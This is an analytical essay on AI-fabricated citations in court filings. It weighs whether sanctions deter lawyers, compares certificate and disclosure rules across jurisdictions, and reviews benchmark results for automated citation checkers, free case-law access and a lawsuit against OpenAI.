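Lawyers facing sanctions have a reason to claim ignorance rather than admit indifference, so their statements are poor evidence of what they knew. Judge Aycock did not believe Kathleen Wilson when she said she had not known that AI could invent cases. In *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, Belanger (2025) reviewed 23 cases in which courts had sanctioned lawyers and found common excuses, although many of the judges had noted that admitting to using AI was the simplest way to reduce a sanction.

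Surveys don't settle the question either. Thomson Reuters found that accuracy was the main worry for 40% of the professionals who thought generative AI should not be part of their daily work, but that figure doesn't measure what regular users believe.

Many lawyers probably know that AI can invent cases but think the product they use doesn't. After he was caught, Ramirez told Dinsmore that he still used AI products "which he has been assured will not produce" fake citations.

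### Trust in a tool that is usually right

Damien Charlotin told Kaste that the problem exists "because AI is just too good" without being perfect. A lawyer who tests a tool will usually find that it works. In the best of the Princeton results, 1.23% of citations were false. At that rate, a lawyer who looks up ten citations has an 88% chance of finding no false ones, assuming the errors are independent. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, the chance is still 51%.

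Lawyers who file unchecked briefs without consequence may conclude that the risk is small, even if they hear of someone else being fined. Suppose that 31% of unchecked briefs contain a false citation and that someone notices half of those. A lawyer could then file five unchecked briefs and have a 43% chance of receiving no complaints.

Raja Rajan, a New Jersey lawyer, wrote a brief with one chatbot and asked another whether the citations were accurate, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A federal judge sanctioned a Cherry Hill attorney for filing a brief* (2026). He told the judge, Kai Scott, that he had been pressed for time and had taken a "shortcut". He could not remember whether he had written the brief with Claude, ChatGPT or Grok. Scott had already fined him $2,500 for errors in AI-written briefs, and this time she fined him $5,000. The first fine may have made him more cautious,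 but he relied on the second chatbot instead of looking up the cases.

### Mistakes that continue after exposure

Lawyers whose false citations have just been exposed often include more in their next filing, even though they can expect the court and the other side to read it closely. This suggests that lawyers mostly don't calculate their chances of being caught.

In a New York foreclosure appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the defendant's lawyer cited six nonexistent cases. When the other side noticed, he called them citation or formatting errors and cited more fake cases. His reply brief acknowledged "a serious error" but included more, for a total of 23. Masnick (2026) reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, submitted a corrected brief that also contained new fake cases. The subcommittee chair in Brinsa's account removed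 the quotation marks from his invented quotations but left his inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

These lawyers may have lacked time, skill or access to a good database, or they may have panicked. Doubling the fine fixes none of those problems. Steptoe reports that Judge Aycock blamed a "practice of blindly relying on technology" when she barred two lawyers from her district for two years, which describes a habit more than a calculated risk.

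Some repeated errors may not be failures of deterrence. James Martin Paul, the lawyer in the *ByoPlanet* litigation, used hallucinated citations in eight matters, according to Conventus Law. If he filed them all before any court punished him, they show a bad habit but not how he responds to punishment. Rajan's second brief is better evidence of failed deterrence because it came after a fine for the same kind of mistake. But lawyers who check everything after a first fine attract no attention, so a list of repeat offenders cannot show how often a first fine works.

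The threat of sanctions can still lead careless lawyers to take precautions. A partner who fears a fine can require someone to look up every citation before filing, a routine that works even when nobody is thinking about penalties. A suspension stops a lawyer from filing in that court, whether or not it changes the lawyer's mind. Criminologists call this incapacitation, and for repeat offenders it justifies a severe sanction better than deterrence does.

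### Deadlines, billing and built-in AI

Lawyers often blame a lack of time. Liu and colleagues cite three federal cases, in New York, Kansas and New Mexico, in which lawyers gave this reason for not checking AI citations carefully. It is partly an excuse, since Tae Sture in Indianapolis had known about his dispute for weeks before he filed a brief at 11 p.m. But an AI tool can produce a finished-looking draft minutes before a deadline, when a lawyer without one would have had to file something shorter or ask for more time.

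Lawyers on fixed fees have more financial reason to skip checking citations than lawyers who bill by the hour. An hourly lawyer can charge the client for checking, so skipping it saves the lawyer little except effort, but a lawyer on a fixed fee loses money with every hour spent reading cases. Joe Patrice of Above the Law expects AI to push firms from hourly billing toward a price per item. Kaste notes that this could increase time pressure and make lawyers more tempted to accept a first draft. This shift is only a prediction, so it can't explain the filings of 2025.

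Patrice also says vendors are forcing AI into almost all the software lawyers use, which makes it harder to avoid. In *Farris*, an April 2026 case, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the Sixth Circuit wrote that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", according to Vaquill AI. But built-in AI doesn't explain why a lawyer would file a citation without reading the case.

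### The expected cost of not checking

A simple calculation shows how these explanations interact. Suppose that a brief has 30 citations and that checking each one takes ten minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. Checking then costs $1,500. Suppose also that an unchecked brief has a 31% chance of containing a false citation, that someone finds half of these errors, and that every error found leads to a penalty. Then

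expected penalty = 0.31 × 0.5 × penalty

The expected cost of a $3,000 fine is $465, less than a third of the cost of checking. For the widely reported $109,700 Oregon penalty, it is about $17,000. The expected cost equals the cost of checking when the penalty is about $9,700. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Expected cost at $3,000 | Expected cost at $109,700 |
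|---|---|---|
| Half of errors found, all penalized | $465 | $17,000 |
| All errors found and penalized | $930 | $34,000 |
| Half found, 27% of those penalized | $126 | $4,600 |
| Half found, all penalized, but the lawyer believes only 3% of drafts contain an error | $45 | $1,650 |

The 27% in the third row is the share of American decisions involving lawyers that record a sum of money. Judges who call fines of $3,000 too small are right, because the fine alone would not make full checking worthwhile even if every fabricated citation were caught.

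If the damage to a lawyer's reputation from getting caught costs more than about $6,700 in lost work, full checking pays for itself even when the fine is only $3,000. Losing one client could cost that much. A cheaper check might pay for itself without counting reputation. The 31% covers only cases that don't exist or have the wrong name, and a lawyer can find those by looking up each citation, which takes a minute or two. Checking 30 citations this way takes at most an hour, or $300 of the lawyer's time, compared with an expected fine of $465.

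A lawyer who calculated correctly would therefore usually look the cases up. Some may not because they underestimate the risk, as in the last row. A lawyer who thinks that only 3% of AI drafts contain a false citation would put the expected cost at $45 under the ordinary fine, and even the Oregon total would barely justify checking. Correcting that belief could change behavior more than raising the fine.

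Oregon's schedule of fines looks like an even weaker deterrent. At an error rate of 1.23%, an AI draft with 30 citations contains 0.37 false ones on average. If courts find half of those and fine lawyers $500 for each, the expected fine is about $92. That is far below the $15,000 that ComplexDiscovery suggests firms compare with the cost of checking such a draft, because its calculation treats every citation as fabricated. Judge Clarke had good reason to doubt that the fines would deter lawyers without an award of fees as well.

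### Objections to heavier penalties

Liu and colleagues call sanctions "reactive and unevenly applied" and argue that they do not address the underlying causes. By the time a court punishes anyone, the other side has usually paid for the search that exposed the fake citations. A fee award can reimburse that expense whether or not it deters other lawyers, so the objection that sanctions are reactive applies more to fines than to fee awards.

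The unevenness of sanctions is partly deliberate. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) finds that American courts have imposed sanctions where errors were numerous or serious, or where lawyers responded evasively, and have declined to do so where they found no bad faith, as in *United States v. Cohen*. Treating honest lawyers more leniently is fair, but it makes the penalty for the original mistake harder to predict.

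EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* questions Manasco's approach in *Johnson v. Dunn*. It accepts that hallucinated citations need serious attention, but warns that severe public sanctions can damage a lawyer's whole career and argues that courts should leave room for responsible use of a valuable technology. Proportionality is a reasonable concern in a case with five false citations. But Manasco chose not to suspend the lawyers from her district, and anyone can use AI responsibly by reading the cases it suggests.

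Severe sanctions may also discourage lawyers from being honest about their mistakes. The Butler Snow lawyers apologized and were still removed from their case, so another lawyer might conclude that admitting a mistake does little good. Judges can reduce that risk by saying that candor would have led to a lesser sanction, as the Fifth Circuit did in February 2026 when it punished a lawyer who had not been forthcoming.

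### Rising use and falling error rates

The number of cases could rise even if sanctions were working well. Suppose that lawyers file 1,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 3% contain a false citation, which makes 30 bad briefs. If they later file 10,000 and sanctions have helped to cut the rate to 1%, there are 100 bad briefs. AI-assisted filings have risen tenfold, the error rate has fallen by two thirds, and cases have still more than tripled:

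10 × 1/3 ≈ 3.3

Manasco could not know how many cases there would have been without the fines, so her remark about the number of cases to cite does not answer this point.

AI use has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That share could not have risen much further, but each associate may be using AI for more tasks. Liu and colleagues also expect cheaper drafting to increase the total number of filings, an example of the Jevons paradox, in which making something more efficient leads people to use more of it.

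Growth in AI use explains the rise in 2025 less well than the rise in 2026. Charlotin's American entries involving lawyers rose almost fifteenfold, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. If the error rate had fallen by two thirds that year and courts had noticed the same share of errors, AI-assisted filings would have had to grow about 44-fold. Growth that large is hard to believe, even though judges were also looking harder and the 2024 count is probably incomplete. In 2026 the entries were on pace to reach about 465, a little over twice the 2025 figure. Use could easily have grown faster than that, so the error rate per AI-assisted filing may well have fallen.

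A falling error rate would not prove that sanctions work, because better tools would reduce false citations even if lawyers checked no more than before. Charlotin told Robert that hallucinations are "mostly a technical issue", and he largely credits better models and tools for the recent decline in cases worldwide.

Scientific publishing offers a rough comparison, since courts don't punish researchers for invented references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found a sharp rise in non-existent ones after language models came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025. The similar timing suggests that the spread of AI caused much of the rise in both fields. The comparison cannot show whether sanctions limited the rise in legal filings, because nobody has measured comparable error rates for the two fields.

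### What data would decide the matter

Nobody seems to have published a study that follows lawyers' filings before and after a sanction. Nagin describes a related problem in early research on crime. Crime rates and punishments affect each other, so comparing the two could not show which was the cause. Courts have likewise raised penalties because cases kept coming, so their rising together is weak evidence of whether penalties work.

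A better study would take random samples of briefs, check every citation whether or not a judge had complained, and record whether the lawyer had used AI. It could compare lawyers' work before and after a sanction with that of unsanctioned lawyers in the same courts over the same period. Researchers could also compare briefs in Oregon, which has a schedule of fines, with briefs in a neighboring state without such a schedule. They could ask lawyers how likely they think a false citation is, and whether reading about a fine changes their answer.

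After Judge Manasco's hearing in *Johnson v. Dunn*, Butler Snow paid an outside firm to check filings by the lawyers involved and some of their colleagues. Twenty-eight of the firm's lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabricated ones. The result suggests that the false citations in the case were not part of a long pattern, but the review covered only one team and almost entirely the period before the sanction.

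A study of whether sanctions deter false citations would need a large sample because such citations are rare. If 1% of briefs contained a false citation and sanctions cut this to 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 briefs from before the sanctions and 4,700 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. At one hour per brief, checking the citations would take 9,400 hours.

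## Certificates, checking software and free access to case law

Courts sanction lawyers only after a false citation has wasted someone's time. Other measures are meant to keep false citations from reaching a judge. Some courts make the person who signs a filing vouch for its citations, others require a label on AI-written text, and researchers are testing software that checks citations.

### Certificates about citations

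The immigration judges of the Upper Tribunal saw a considerable increase in fictitious authorities in the second half of 2025, despite the publicity around *Ayinde*. In response, the tribunal changed the form that starts a judicial review. The old statement of truth covered the "facts and matters" in the application. In the new one, a lawyer confirms that every authority in the form and its attachments exists, can be found using the citation given, and supports the point it is cited for. The tribunal warned that anyone who signs the new statement in a case with false authorities should ordinarily expect a referral.

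The second confirmation would cover a citation like *El Gendi*, whose number leads to a different case. The third covers misattributed citations, which a quick search won't reveal.

Florida changed its general rule on signatures instead. In early 2026 several of the state's judicial circuits, which group its trial courts by region, had begun imposing their own requirements. The Eighteenth Judicial Circuit (2026), for example, wanted signers to certify that they had independently verified all facts, authorities and citations. In *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), the state's supreme court called such orders reasonable but complained that they had created a "patchwork" of obligations. It amended the statewide rule on 28 May, effective 15 June. Anyone who signs a filing now represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited", and local courts may no longer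 require their own AI disclosures or certificates.

Florida's new clause is stricter than Rule 11, under which a signer certifies only a belief formed after a reasonable inquiry. The Florida clause has no such qualification, so read literally, it means that a lawyer who searched carefully and still cited a non-existent case has made a false representation. The judge can still decide not to impose a sanction.

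Texas proposed a similar change in June. The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) would require the signer to verify that "the legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". The proposal is more lenient about punishment, since judges would have to presume good faith and could not strike a filing or dismiss a case without first trying a lesser sanction or explaining why one would not be enough. The court expected the rule to take effect on 1 October 2026, but its *Rules Advisories* listed no final approval as of early September. Demir, whose paper uses data from 19 October, still describes the rule as a proposal. He also notes that the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate.

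| What the signer vouches for | Upper Tribunal | Florida | Texas proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority exists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quotations are genuine | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
| The authority supports the point | Yes | Unclear | Only that the holding is not fabricated |
| Applies to self-represented litigants | No | Yes | Yes |

The Texas court added that it did not intend the rule to cover disputes about how to interpret a real case. That protects a lawyer who reads a precedent generously, but judges will sometimes struggle to tell a generous reading from an invented holding.

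Critics have long called certificates redundant because lawyers already have a duty to check their citations. In late 2023 the Fifth Circuit proposed that lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had reviewed everything it wrote. An article in Texas Lawbook objected that the proposal largely repeated existing rules and could lead to side disputes about the certificate. The court dropped the proposal in 2024.

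Lawyers already had a duty to check their citations, as critics said, but a certificate requires them to confirm the citations at filing, when they can still look them up. It also makes it harder for them to claim later that they never thought of the danger. *Witkins* offers mixed evidence on whether requiring confirmation works. The Oregon Supreme Court's demand that the people behind the petition confirm each citation led them to check and admit to fabrications, but their reply contained new ones.

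A certificate also does little if nobody reads it. In the Aberdeen case, Mark McClinton let another lawyer add his signature to briefs he had not seen. At Gordon & Thompson, the firm in the Birmingham City University case, a member of staff signed above a solicitor's printed name. A certificate above the signature would probably not have changed what happened in either case. Courts could instead ask for something nobody can supply out of habit, such as a link to each cited case in a public database.

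### The Civil Justice Council's position

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, asked for less than the Upper Tribunal did. Its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), proposed no new rule for written legal arguments and statements of case (the documents that set out each side's claim or defense), as long as each document names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it.

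The working group reasoned that lawyers already have a duty not to mislead the court. It also worried that a longer declaration would prompt more questions and cause delays. Naming the AI tool might suggest that responsibility had shifted from the lawyer to the tool.

The interim report proposed stricter rules for evidence. For witness statements used at trial, a lawyer would have to declare that AI had not generated, strengthened or rephrased what the witness said. Experts would have to explain how they had used AI, except for administrative tasks such as transcription. The report cites a survey of 525 expert witnesses, 20% of whom had used AI in that role.

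Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026) reports strong consensus in the Civil Justice Council's consultation that lawyers' drafting needed no extra AI rules. The Council's final report, published in the autumn, recommended that people declare the use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports, as Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reported on 30 October. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* adds that the Council wants these requirements in a practice direction, which supplements the main court rules.

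Declarations about evidence will stop few fabricated citations, because most appear in legal arguments. Naming a responsible lawyer would help with cases like *Munir*, in which the grounds carried only the firm's name and Judge Blundell had to order the firm to identify the author. But a name does not show that the lawyer looked up the citations, whereas the Upper Tribunal's form at least includes a question about whether they did.

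The interim report also left out self-represented litigants, who account for most of the entries in Matthew Lee's British tracker. The working group thought a declaration might alert judges to possible errors in these litigants' documents, but recognized that litigants might ignore the requirement. It also did not want to discourage people without lawyers from using a tool that could help them.

### Labels for AI use

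Some courts require filers to disclose their use of AI. In the federal court for northern Texas, a brief prepared with generative AI must carry a disclosure on its first page. A May 2025 order by Magistrate Judge José Arteaga in Pennsylvania requires filers to identify the tool, how they used it and exactly which passages it generated, and to certify that every citation is accurate. The Civil Justice Council notes that in New South Wales, witness statements must declare that AI did not generate their content, and lawyers who use AI for written arguments must verify in the document that the authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant.

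An AI label could help a busy judge decide which filings to check first, but only while some filings don't have one. Joe Patrice of Above the Law expects labels to become meaningless once AI is in nearly every program lawyers use. The Civil Justice Council thinks it may soon be difficult to tell when and how a lawyer has used AI. Nearly all the law students in the survey that Hicks cites already used it at work. If their firms labelled every document prepared with AI, judges would see the label on almost every filing.

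Lawyers also cannot label AI use they do not know about. Tahir Mohammed's best guess was that he had clicked on Google's "AI Mode" by accident, and the local lawyers in Aberdeen did not know that AI had been used in writing the briefs. All three could in good faith have denied using AI. A certificate about the citations avoids this problem because whether a citation is false does not depend on who or what wrote it.

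### How a citation checker works

Software could do some of the checking that certificates demand. A checker follows roughly the steps a careful person would:

1. It finds each citation in the text and separates the case name, volume, series and page. It also extracts any quotation and the point the lawyer cites the case for.
2. It looks up the volume, series and page in a database.
3. It compares the name in the database with the name in the brief.
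4. It opens the decision, goes to the cited page and searches for the quoted words.
5. It judges whether the decision supports the lawyer's point.

For example, the brief by Mike Lindell's lawyers cited *Perkins v. Federal Fruit & Produce Co.*, 945 F.3d 1242. A search for that number returns a Ninth Circuit case about fraud against the government, so the checker would flag the citation at step 3 without reading either decision. The last step is much harder because it requires judging what the decision means, which ordinary text matching cannot do.

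Liu and colleagues, the Princeton researchers who measured how often ChatGPT invents cases, also built LePhantomCite, a test for citation checkers. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 AI-written statements of what a case decided, most of them wrong. In total, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations were false.

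The researchers ran several models as agents, with each model choosing its own next step. It could query CourtListener (the free case law database), search the web or read a decision, and it kept a running list of citations it had confirmed, rejected or not yet resolved. On the 390 excerpts reserved for the final test, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest among the models in the researchers' own agent system, with a recall of 84.4% and an F1 score of 55.0%.

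Recall is the share of the planted errors that the checker found. Precision is the share of its flags that pointed to a real error. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Solving for precision gives

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

So about four in ten of GPT-5's flags were correct and six were false alarms.

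The researchers also tested a newer system, Anthropic's Claude Code agent running Opus 4.8. Its precision was 76.1%, meaning about one flag in four was a false alarm, but it found only 62.8% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 68.8%. The table shows the share of errors that each system found.

| Planted error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% | 93.5% |
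| Mismatched name | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated holding | 83.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5's perfect score on non-existent cases is less impressive than it looks because the researchers cited series of law reports that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", whereas chatbots usually invent a number in a real series. GPT-5 also found all the mismatched names, which are closer to what courts see. It found 95% of the misquotations, a strong result given that only a word or two had been replaced by a synonym.

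### False alarms in an ordinary brief

About a quarter of the citations in the test were false, far more than in most briefs. When fewer citations are false, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms. If each flag concerns one citation, the results imply that GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 40% of the sound citations and Claude Code about 6%. At those rates, in a brief with 30 citations, one of them false, GPT-5 would raise about 12 false alarms and Claude Code about two. These are rough estimates, because the researchers counted flagged passages and one citation can have several.

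Which system is better depends on who uses it. A lawyer about to file a brief should prefer GPT-5's results, because looking up a dozen real cases is a small burden compared with missing a fake one. A court that screened every filing would get too many false alarms from GPT-5 and might choose the more precise system, even though it misses more fake cases. A person still needs to check the citations with either system.

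The excerpts were also short, with a median of two citations, yet GPT-5 used up its 30-step limit on 29.5% of them. One brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations, so checking a whole brief would take many more steps and give the agent more chances to lose track.

A checker needs access to real cases. Without search tools, GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors, and almost two thirds of its flags were false alarms. This casts doubt on the method used by Raja Rajan, the New Jersey lawyer who asked a second chatbot whether the first one's citations were accurate. Even established legal products can fail. Jennifer DeMaster said Westlaw's Quick Check missed a non-existent case in the Wisconsin litigation.

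Both companies have released stronger models since the test, and other designs may help with holdings. Demir tried "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of answers and give a probability for each instead of writing text. When the right holding was missing from the list, Jev, the most cautious of them, picked a wrong one 30% of the time, compared with 38% for the best text-writing model. But it also answered "none of these" for 26% of passages whose correct holding was on the list.

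Demir also combined the two kinds of model, accepting an answer only when both agreed and sending the rest to a person. This halved the number of wrong citations, and the lawyer has extra reading only where the models disagree.

### What paid databases hide

American court decisions are in the public domain, but no free service holds them all. The federal courts' system, PACER, charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search, according to Liu and colleagues. Of the 27,949 different citations in the briefs they collected, CourtListener could not find 2,854, or about 10%. Most of those used Westlaw or Lexis numbers, which only those companies' databases can reliably look up.

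These gaps lead checking software to flag real cases as fake. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code about 11%. The better systems searched elsewhere before deciding. When CourtListener had no entry for *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, GPT-5 searched the web, found a federal court document that quoted the same citation, and correctly accepted the case as real. A self-represented litigant who got no result from CourtListener might not know to search elsewhere.

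Missing page numbers are the main reason for the poor results on page references. The numbers come from commercial publishers' editions, and free copies often omit them. About a fifth of the decisions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. A better model cannot recover a number missing from its source, but it may find another source. When checking a reference to *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, GPT-5 found other documents that marked the pages on its 28th step.

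Checking what a decision says is easier when the model has the full text. The strongest models that Demir and Canbaz tested under those conditions made few mistakes. Their test is not directly comparable with LePhantomCite, but it suggests that finding the right text is a large part of the difficulty.

Liu and colleagues argue for free public access to all case law. They are most concerned about self-represented litigants, who can face sanctions for false citations but rarely subscribe to a legal database. They warn that if penalties keep rising while reliable checking stays expensive, these litigants may give up on AI, and hiring a lawyer may be cheaper and less risky than using AI responsibly.

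Their model is Canada, where the lawyers' regulators fund CanLII, a free database with generally complete coverage of decisions since 2001. One Canadian tribunal told a litigant that verifying a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII". In the United States, not every case can be verified with a simple search of a free database.

Free access to case law would make checking citations fairer, but would not ensure that people do it. False citations still reach courts in Canada and England, where anyone can search recent judgments for free. Many of the American lawyers in these cases had Lexis or Westlaw and did not use it. The strongest argument for free access is that it would help people who want to check citations but can't, and would make automated checkers more accurate for everyone.

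### Training and office policies

Lawyers' training and written policies have a poor record in the known cases. Sullivan & Cromwell had compulsory courses and a rule that someone must check every AI citation. Butler Snow had warned its lawyers two years before the sanctions in *Johnson v. Dunn*. At another firm, the lawyer at fault chaired the AI subcommittee. These examples come from firms where something went wrong, so they cannot show how many errors the same policies prevented elsewhere.

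The best evidence for firm policies on AI use is indirect. When Butler Snow's lawyers rechecked the firm's earlier filings, they found no other fabrications. Most of the firm's lawyers may have followed its policy, but they may also have rarely used AI. Nobody ran the same check at a firm without a policy.

Training probably helps most where people do not know that AI invents cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts add lessons on verifying AI citations to the help they already give self-represented litigants, and Florida's new order allows its courts to do so. More training is unlikely to help much with lawyers who already know the risk. A firm could instead refuse to file a brief until a second person has opened every cited case and initialled a list. This resembles the line-by-line check that Patrice recommends, and a manager can see at once whether anyone has done it.

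### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

All these measures put the burden on the people who use AI. The insurer Nippon Life is trying to shift some of it to the developer. In March 2026 it sued OpenAI over a woman's frivolous legal actions, which it blames on advice from ChatGPT. When NPR reported on the suit a month later, OpenAI denied that it had merit, and no court had yet ruled on the claim. Because Nippon Life was the woman's opponent and not a ChatGPT customer, it has to persuade a court that OpenAI is responsible for harm that a user caused to someone else. If it succeeds, developers would have a financial reason to make chatbots indicate when they lack information about a case, which the usual tests of AI models do not reward. Lawyers who file fabricated citations would still be responsible for them, because whoever signs a filing has a duty to check it.
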